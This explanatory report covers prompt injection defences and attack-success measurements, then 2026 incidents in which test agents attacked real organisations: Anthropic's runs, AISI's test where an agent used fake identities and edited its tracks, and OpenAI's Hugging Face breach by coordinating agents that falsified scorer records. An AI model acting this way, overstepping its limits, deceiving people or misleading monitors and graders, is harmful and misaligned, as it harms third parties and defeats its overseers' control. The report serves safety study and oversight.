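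David C therefore prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage a confused model can do.

### Three conditions and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simple test for the risk of data theft. An agent is at risk if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out. Copilot met all three conditions, although the third was easy to overlook.

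Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

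An agent that needs all three requires a person's approval or another reliable check. "Change state" covers actions like deleting a file, so an assistant that could delete mail but not send anything would pass Willison's test but break Meta's rule.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule as the best practical advice available, but later added the objection that an agent with only A and C can still do harm. The false murder tip illustrates this, although no attacker was involved. That agent needed no private data to read a stranger's web page and submit a form to the police. Meta itself warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. At PocketOS, an agent with B and C deleted the database without any prompt injection.

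### What a mail assistant would lose

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant that summarises new mail, searches old mail and sends replies. Removing any one property prevents a stranger's email from leading to data theft, but also takes away something the user wanted.

| Property removed | How the assistant works | What the user loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: untrusted content | Reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with new customers, job applicants and anyone else not on the list | An attacker takes over a trusted sender's account |
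| B: private data | Cannot see the mailbox, calendar or files | Replies that depend on past messages or a free appointment | An injected instruction makes it send spam |
| C: sending and changing things | Summarises and drafts; a person approves each message to an unfamiliar recipient | Replies while the user is asleep or busy | A misleading summary, or an approval given without reading |

Removing private data is the least practical choice, because almost every real inbox contains some. Meta's example of this arrangement is an assistant running in a test environment. Removing the power to send keeps the assistant most useful, since it can still read everything and draft replies. But this depends on people reading what they approve, which they do less reliably as they tire of approving requests. It also requires engineers to close every outward channel, including those that nobody thinks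 of as tools.

An assistant's permissions can instead change during a task. David C recommends an idea from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. This is a form of least privilege that depends on what the agent has just read. The assistant could search internal files freely until it opened a stranger's email, when it would lose access to those files. It could still summarise the stranger's question about a project, but could not look up the answer.

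### How often attacks succeed

The largest public measurement comes from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, which designed the scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and AI developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The agents handled email and other office tasks, wrote code or operated a computer. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it.

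About 3.2 per cent of these attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw how the agent responded and could revise an attack before submitting it. They also saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker seldom would. Dziemian and colleagues therefore consider the rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind.

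An attacker who can try repeatedly can succeed even when very few attempts work. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5 per cent of attempts, yet participants succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios. They succeeded in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Passing tests also gives less assurance here, because an attacker searches for the inputs that the tests missed.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports that by the autumn, attacks collected in the competition succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The study examined whether this meant the problem was solved.

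The researchers built 100 simulated scenarios, each attacked by a team of 16 AI agents. The agents shared notes, learned from each failure and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario between them. They tried to make the target call a tool unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, they tried to get an assistant that was booking a tutoring session to record somebody's vital signs. Such actions are often harmless, so the test measures whether a model follows a stranger's instructions, not whether it recognises danger. The table shows the results when the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker tested.

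| Model under attack | Scenarios broken within 150 attempts | Scenarios broken within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97 | 99 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 99 | 99 |

Newer Gemini models were much harder to attack, but stronger attackers offset part of the gain. Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in nearly every scenario when the attackers ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The attackers also seem to have learned from earlier attempts. If later attempts had been only as likely to succeed as the first 150, the attackers would have broken about 26 scenarios in 320 attempts. They broke 34, although some of that difference could be luck.

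Google switched off the safeguards outside its models for this test, so the table overstates the risk to somebody using the full product. In a smaller test with those safeguards on, an attacker running on GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with at most 25 attempts at each. The safeguards did not stop every attack, but we can't tell how much they helped because the two tests used different scenarios, attackers and numbers of attempts.

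Test results depend heavily on whether attackers can adapt. Willison describes a 2025 study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. For most of these defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. By revising their attacks, the researchers succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

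### Testing the tests

The result can also depend on how the runs are scored. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several families of models, an AI judge counted 19.6 per cent of attacked runs as compromised, while a simpler automatic check counted 15.4 per cent. Government testers have begun to study such problems. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report on tests by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The participants were more interested in how to test agents than in how the models scored.

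One part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Two models acted as agents and two others as judges, and people checked the results. Some tasks hid a malicious instruction in a file that the agent had to read. The agent failed if it obeyed that instruction or if it refused the user's harmless request. Counting refusals as failures matters when testing a mail assistant, which could otherwise pass by refusing to read any email.

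The testers found few public tests made for agents, so they adapted some from chatbot tests by turning requests for advice into requests for action. They also replaced tools simulated by a language model, because these could return different results each time, which would have made comparisons between languages unfair. The handwritten replacements were consistent and could do no harm outside the test, but they were less realistic. Translation was also difficult, because the testers had to decide which parts of a tool's code a programmer in each country would write in the local language.

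The AI judges examined all of the agent's actions and stated reasoning, as well as its final answer. An agent can carry out a harmful task and then say it refused, and the final reply concealed most of the successful attacks in Gray Swan's competition. People then marked the same runs so that the testers could measure how often the AI judges disagreed with them. However, these people could see the AI judges' verdicts, which may have influenced their own and made the AI judges look more accurate than they were.

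### Can anybody solve it?

Many security specialists expect to contain prompt injection rather than eliminate it. David C thinks it may never be as fully preventable as SQL injection, and advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says it is not a problem one solves and then moves on from. OpenAI tells companies that their access controls must still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. Willison is especially sceptical of filters advertised as catching 95 per cent of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

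Others think a different design could remove the weakness. Gruss attributes it to agents handling trusted and untrusted text in the same "thought process", and believes developers could separate the two more clearly, either within the model or in the software around it. Willison doubts that reliable defences will arrive soon, but he called Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which separates them in the surrounding software, a promising new direction. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend designs that prevent untrusted text from controlling which actions an agent takes.

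The pessimists and the designers disagree less than they seem to. The pessimists argue that a model can always misread a sentence, while the designers try to make sure that a misreading cannot trigger a new action. The evidence from 2026 supports both, since newer models resist far more attacks, but none in Google DeepMind's test resisted them all.

Such a design works by restoring some of the predetermined behaviour that agents were meant to replace. Software can set the steps based on the user's request before the model reads any outside text. That text can then supply a date or a name but cannot add a step. This suits a request to summarise the morning's mail, but not a request to deal with it, because the right steps would then depend on what the senders ask for.

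## Security tests in which agents acted against real organisations

In two sets of security tests in 2026, agents broke into real companies' systems and tried to deceive real people. These were not cases of prompt injection, because no attacker had misled the agents. AI companies and governments run such tests to measure how useful a model would be to a hacker. In the usual exercise, called capture the flag, the tester hides a piece of data (the "flag") on a simulated network and tells the agent to break in and retrieve it. Because the agent is supposed to attack, the exercise is safe only if the agent attacks nothing outside the simulation.

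The agents in Anthropic's tests had internet access by mistake, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, deliberately allowed it in its own tests.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, all in exercises built by the same outside company. The prompts told the agents that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. No prompt specified which systems the agents could attack. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products.

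| Model | Runs | What the agent did to real organisations | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | 1 | Took control of a machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | The run reached its limit on text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company it mistook for the fictional target, copied users' data and deleted a user's account | The company's system stopped responding |
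| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one organisation's system and downloaded files | The agent recognised a real company and stopped |

The seven runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours without human intervention. The entry for Opus 4.7 describes the most aggressive of its four runs. In that run, the agent took about 1,800 actions against the simulated target before it found a real company with nearly the same name. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and took more than 1,800 other actions before the session ended.

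Mythos 5 published its software on PyPI, the public registry for Python programs, so that the fictional company would install it. It spent most of the run trying to get a PyPI account, and at one point looked for money to pay for what it needed. PyPI removed the software within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new software to inspect it, so the agent reached organisations it had not chosen and had no information about.

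In two of the incidents, the task became impossible. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the exercise, but a second configuration error made the command fail. It tried to end the exercise seven more times and searched for other machines between attempts. The research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours.

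### Finding the incidents

Anthropic did not notice these attacks when they happened. It began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, reports a review of 141,006 runs in which an agent could have obtained internet access. The review had found three incidents by 24 July. Anthropic had by then reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

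That quick search, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January, only in August, while it was gathering material for an outside review by METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. At that point Anthropic had not yet discovered the less severe case of the false police tip.

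Six of the 141,006 runs in the first review contained an attack, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic has not published how many of those runs had a live internet connection, or in how many the agent ran out of legitimate options, so this rate does not show how likely an agent with internet access is to attack a third party.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been given false information about their surroundings, and Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. But it acknowledged that Opus 4.7 had continued after recognising that the company was real, and that Mythos 5 had gone to lengths at which a person would probably have realised this was no longer an exercise.

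By 31 August, Anthropic had identified two failures in the models as well as the security failure. The September assessment calls them biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is doing, and recklessness, which means continuing a task even when this could cause harm. An agent can have either fault without the other. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company and attacked it anyway, because it assumed the organisers had arranged this. Mythos 5 showed both faults.

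An early passage in Mythos 5's written reasoning shows how the bias worked. The agent noted that if this were the real internet, publishing the software would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it wasn't on the real internet, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct but which the agent took as a sign that they were staged. When security companies' scanners later installed the software, the agent treated them as part of the exercise.

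Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. The PocketOS "confession" was weak evidence for the same reason, although that agent condemned its actions instead of excusing them as these models did.

To check the written reasoning, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the agent had received, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the agent had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of cases. This gap overstates the bias, because the researchers asked the copies directly whether each result was real, while the agent often didn't address the question. The agent had also been told that it had no internet access, which was a legitimate reason for some doubt.

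A second check is more convincing because the false instruction was the same throughout. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the software, up to about 88 per cent of its answers were yes. The share had fallen to about 15 per cent by the 250th action and was close to zero by the time the model published the software. Over the same period, the evidence that the internet was real grew stronger.

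### Rerunning the attacks with altered evidence

Anthropic's main experiments used resampling. Researchers take the transcript of a run up to a chosen point, alter something in it, and have the model continue many times. Another model then counts how often the harmful action follows. The rest of the transcript stays the same, so a change in behaviour can be traced to the alteration. The three models in the July report responded differently.

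| Model | Effect of evidence that the system was real | What reliably prevented the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It admitted the possibility more often but went ahead about as often | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet |
| Internal research model | It stopped in 5.5 per cent of reruns | A sentence added to its own reasoning saying that the situation was real |
| Opus 4.7 | None, since it already knew the company was real | A note from the operator prohibiting access |

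When Mythos 5 saw stronger signs of a real system shortly before it committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. An operator reading its doubts would therefore have learned little about what it was going to do. With the plain statement, it never uploaded the software by its original route, though in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

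Opus 4.7 was more responsive to whether it had permission. In unaltered reruns, it acted against the real company 69 per cent of the time, counting harmless steps such as reading public pages. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to 23 per cent, nearly all of it reading, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. A clearer prompt alone might have prevented this incident.

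The research model's results undermine a hopeful conclusion from July, when Anthropic observed that only the newest of the three models stopped by itself. That was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. But when the researchers reran the moment at which the model recognised a real company, and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of cases. If it had the same, independent chance of stopping in every group of ten actions, it would have stopped within 200 actions about 68 per cent of the time (1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.68). If the groups were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth, and in either case the agent could have done much more harm.

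A reminder of the rules soon became less effective. The researchers inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to interact only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the message came immediately before its next action. It stopped in 40 per cent when the message came three turns earlier, although the message was still in its memory. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the agent's recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction. In a run of nearly 1,900 actions, a warning at the start may therefore be a weak safeguard, however well it is worded.

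Telling the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty was more effective. It then ended the task every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had looked for a way to end its task, but the one it found did not work.

Resampling has its own weaknesses. Each rerun starts from a transcript in which the agent has already gone far in one direction, so the results partly reflect its tendency to continue. AI graders also classified most of the results. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between altered and unaltered transcripts than in any single percentage. It also examined the models' internal activity for signs that Mythos 5 doubted its own claims about a simulation, but considers the hints it found inconclusive.

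### The same test with newer models

Anthropic built a simulated version of such a task to see how other models would behave from the start. The agent received a capture-the-flag exercise on a realistic simulated internet, which it could solve only by going outside the stated limits. The researchers counted the runs in which the agent did at least one severely harmful thing, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

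Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic presents this as an improvement, which is true relative to Mythos 5, but the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21 and 22 per cent. The results therefore suggest that Mythos 5 was unusually bad, rather than that the models are steadily improving. Opus 4.7 had also attacked a real company in four runs, so a comparatively low score in this test seems to offer little reassurance.

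Anthropic warns against applying these rates to the real world. The AI auditor that ran the simulation was trying to provoke misconduct, and nobody knows how often an agent in normal use meets an impossible task with unclear limits. In every harmful run, the agent had also said, correctly, that its surroundings were fake in some way. If the simulation contained clues that it was fake, such as messages that read as if a language model had written them, the agent's conclusion was justified and its behaviour is less worrying. Anthropic still considers it a concern, because an agent that thinks anything is allowed in a simulation will do harm whenever it mistakes the real world for one.

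Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but it now says one of its decisions was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. During training it had made two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on deliberately impossible tasks where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. Anthropic chose the other version because staff found it much more usable and its safety scores were only slightly worse. In a later experiment, a version with more training on impossible tasks scored about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, against about 4.1 for Mythos 5.

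Biased reasoning can also mislead the systems that monitor an agent. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through one of its AI monitors, which reviews runs after they finish. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the agent's claims about a simulation led it to conclude that no real harm was involved. When the researchers showed it only the actions and their results, without the agent's reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent. The research model posed the opposite problem, because its actions alone gave the monitor little reason for concern. The monitor caught that incident only because the agent eventually wrote about the harm it had done.

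### The UK test, with deliberate internet access

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in a total of 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' filters and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

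In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent messages and files directly to other people, one of whom became suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment.

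AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented the agent from succeeding. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21 per cent) included unsanctioned actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took two such actions, both in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). If the two models were equally prone to them, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in fifty. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left. The other five models took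 no unsanctioned actions, but they had only 44 runs between them, too few to show that any one of them is safe.

| | Anthropic's incidents | AISI's incident |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Accidental | Deliberate |
| What the agents were told | They had no internet access | Nothing that ruled out using the internet against outsiders |
| Runs with attacks on outsiders | 7, found among millions of transcripts | 10 of 122 |
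| Discovery | Up to seven months later, in a search of old transcripts | Three days after it began, through security monitoring |
| Outcome | Intruders in several organisations' systems | Failed attempts, with no known harm |

The UK incident also makes Anthropic's September assessment look too narrow. In it, Anthropic found that no agent had tried to hide its actions or coordinate with others, and concluded that the models had shown severe forms of known faults. The assessment did not cover AISI's test, in which Mythos 5 used false identities and covered its tracks. By October, Anthropic was describing the model's behaviour in that test as severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

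### A risk judgement that nobody revisited

AISI explains the behaviour partly by the agent's persistence at a hard task. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), after stories in which a genie grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. In a number of runs, faulty prompts made the problem worse by leading the agent to believe that no solution existed within the limits of the task. In other runs, the agent had the instructions it needed and still went outside them. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

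Its most important admission is that AISI had weighed and accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The original decision may well have been right. An earlier model with the same access might have downloaded its tools and then failed at the exercise, because it could not have kept up several false identities over a long run.

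AISI kept the arrangements the same and changed the agent, which is the reverse of distribution shift. The agent had the same internet access as before, but a more capable model could do far more with it, so the action space grew without anyone granting new permissions. An approval for "an agent with internet access" therefore goes out of date each time someone installs a better model, even if no settings change. The same applies when a company upgrades the model behind its coding agent or mail assistant.

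AISI paused its riskiest security tests. It was able to resume most of its evaluations around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Testers must now justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default, and software monitors runs as they happen. Anthropic has asked its outside testers to adopt similar rules. These include confirming that a task can be solved and phrasing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). An agent that is told it has no internet access but finds a connection may conclude that the connection is part of a simulation, whereas an instruction not to use the internet would still apply.

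### Are the attacks an artefact of testing?

These agents were told to hack something, had no filters to stop them and, in many runs, faced a task that was broken or seemed impossible, so the tests may reveal little about agents in normal use. OpenAI told Scientific American that AISI's tests took place under "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use". The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* points out that all four of Anthropic's incidents involved the same outside company, and treats them as a problem with how the industry obtains its tests rather than as four independent model failures.

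Without the configuration error, none of Anthropic's agents would have reached a real company. The missing filters also mattered. Anthropic found that the filters on its released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The software behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's, perhaps because that model's actions looked like a normal exercise. The rates from these tests, including the 21 and 82 per cent figures, are not estimates of how often a customer's agent will attack a third party.

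But the test conditions explain how the agents got the opportunity better than why some took it. A filter blocks an action that the model has already chosen, so switching it off does not explain the choice. Models also behaved very differently under identical conditions in Anthropic's simulation, where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12 per cent. The false statement about internet access cannot explain AISI's incident, because AISI openly allowed that access.

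Anthropic also gave its models ordinary programming and data tasks that it had deliberately made impossible to complete without crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 per cent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70 per cent, while Mythos 5.1 never tried. Agents also meet obstacles in real work, such as the mismatched login details at PocketOS. Anthropic gives some partners access to Mythos 5 without its security filters, so unfiltered models are available outside tests too.

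AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examines the most plausible defence of the agents, that they thought nobody real was involved. The researchers placed Mythos 5 in simulated versions of the original test. It often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though Mythos 5 was the most striking case. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

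That advice seems sound for deciding whether a fault exists, but it is less useful for deciding whether the fault has been fixed, because a model that suspects a test may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. Anthropic credits changes in training for the improvement in its newer models, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains it. More simulated tests of the same kind would not settle this, since a model could recognise those too.

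### What outside reviewers have checked

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR in September for an independent investigation of its four incidents. For an initial eight weeks, the agreement gives METR access to transcripts and allows staff to share confidential information. AISI also intended to have METR review its own incident. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on either organisation's incidents.

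It did publish a review of part of a different document, Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but removed nothing.

AISI's study is so far the closest thing to an outside check on Anthropic's explanation of Mythos 5, and it found the same habit of inventing reasons to believe the environment was simulated. But AISI was responsible for the test it was investigating, so no independent reviewer has reported on either organisation's role. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run on PyPI, which lets other researchers check at least that part of its account.

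## Hundreds of agents in one test: the Hugging Face incident

In AISI's test, a few agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. About two weeks earlier, agents in a security test at OpenAI had cooperated on a far larger scale. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

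Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated these numbers from the agents' messages and transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an AI safety organisation, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another one. OpenAI gave its own account the same day, 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

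### Two months of warnings

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 capture-the-flag tasks. OpenAI ran it without the filters it uses in released products. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, carried out most of the agents' attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software from an internal service they shared.

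Agents had begun using that service as a message board during training in May. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed for its task left a note asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and started writing their own. The table, based on OpenAI's technical report, shows how the company responded over the following two months.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
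|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the board, and agents going online without permission | Did not make the board known to the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using the board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity put the shared service out of action | Repaired the service, which erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July |
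| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new board and attacked Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19–21 July | An alert revealed agents inside OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the tests, found the link to Hugging Face and disclosed it on 21 July |

Between 8 and 13 July, agents escaped their isolated environment, broke into outside systems and in some cases falsified records of their actions to mislead the test's automated scorer. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or about five a minute, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent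 root-cause investigations*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents could also read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, such as passwords for internal systems. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

The two investigations differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of making contact, the agents could produce the expected answer to any task without solving it, but they believed the scorer would reject an answer obtained that way. OpenAI also describes this belief but says it was false. Its scorer checked only the answer, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score. If Wijk and colleagues are right about the motive, keeping the solutions out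 of reach would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

### What a group adds to the risk

Agents in a group can spread discoveries to each other. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login details that somebody had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. The next day it found a weakness in the company's systems. After a second agent reproduced the result, hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to use it.

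As an invented example, if each of 20,000 agents has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a particular weakness, about two will find it. If the agents are isolated, the other 19,998 are no more dangerous than before, and both discoveries are lost when the runs end. But if they share a message board, every agent that reads it can use the weakness. The rate at which single agents discover a weakness can therefore badly understate how much a group will exploit it.

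The board also outlasted the runs. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that created the board passed its work to a newer agent when its computing budget was running low. Limiting the length of a run therefore did little to limit the project.

Groups can also divide work. The newer agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments to help the rest, even though doing so would probably make them fail their own tasks. PHASEONE[big] also had recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. However, agents duplicated one another's work and ignored requests to pause.

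In a group, one agent's output becomes part of another's surroundings, so the observation oₜ in the booking agent's notation now includes whatever other agents have written. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems, recognised that this went beyond its task and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although no person had authorised anything. The message worked much like a prompt injection, but it came from another agent in the same test.

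More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in. Some agents refused. One called the activity "clearly unethical" and left, and others took destructive steps to stop a transfer of private data.

Reviewing runs one at a time can miss all this. A note about a missing file looks like a minor oddity in one agent's transcript and becomes important only when other agents answer it. Stopping the agent that wrote it would also leave the note for others to find. Still, reviewing individual agents would have helped. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

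### Why the warnings did not stop the test

The OpenAI staff who investigated the June alert had identified the message board, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not know that it existed or why it mattered. The purpose of the test may also explain the decision of 27 June. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to look for security flaws, so suspicious network activity could have looked like the test working as intended.

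In July, OpenAI treated the outage mainly as a security problem in the shared service. Repairing the service closed some of the routes the agents had used but did not change the agents. The research model had trained while the first board existed, and its agents built another within about a day after testing resumed. OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had increased during one of the training runs that produced the model. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools were missing or broken.

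OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning in many of its training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. As in AISI's case, the organisation had safeguards but did not apply them where its most capable agents were working with the fewest restrictions.

Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for workarounds. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one of the others. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board.

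### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model, locked away its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and put its largest planned training run on hold. It is building better isolated test environments with less access to shared services and the internet. It now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and uses tools in an evaluation or in training by trial and error.

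New rules specify who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the alert on 27 June had counted as severe, anyone who wanted the test to continue would have had to show that it was a false alarm. But a group of agents can do a lot in 30 minutes, and OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severe cases automatically.

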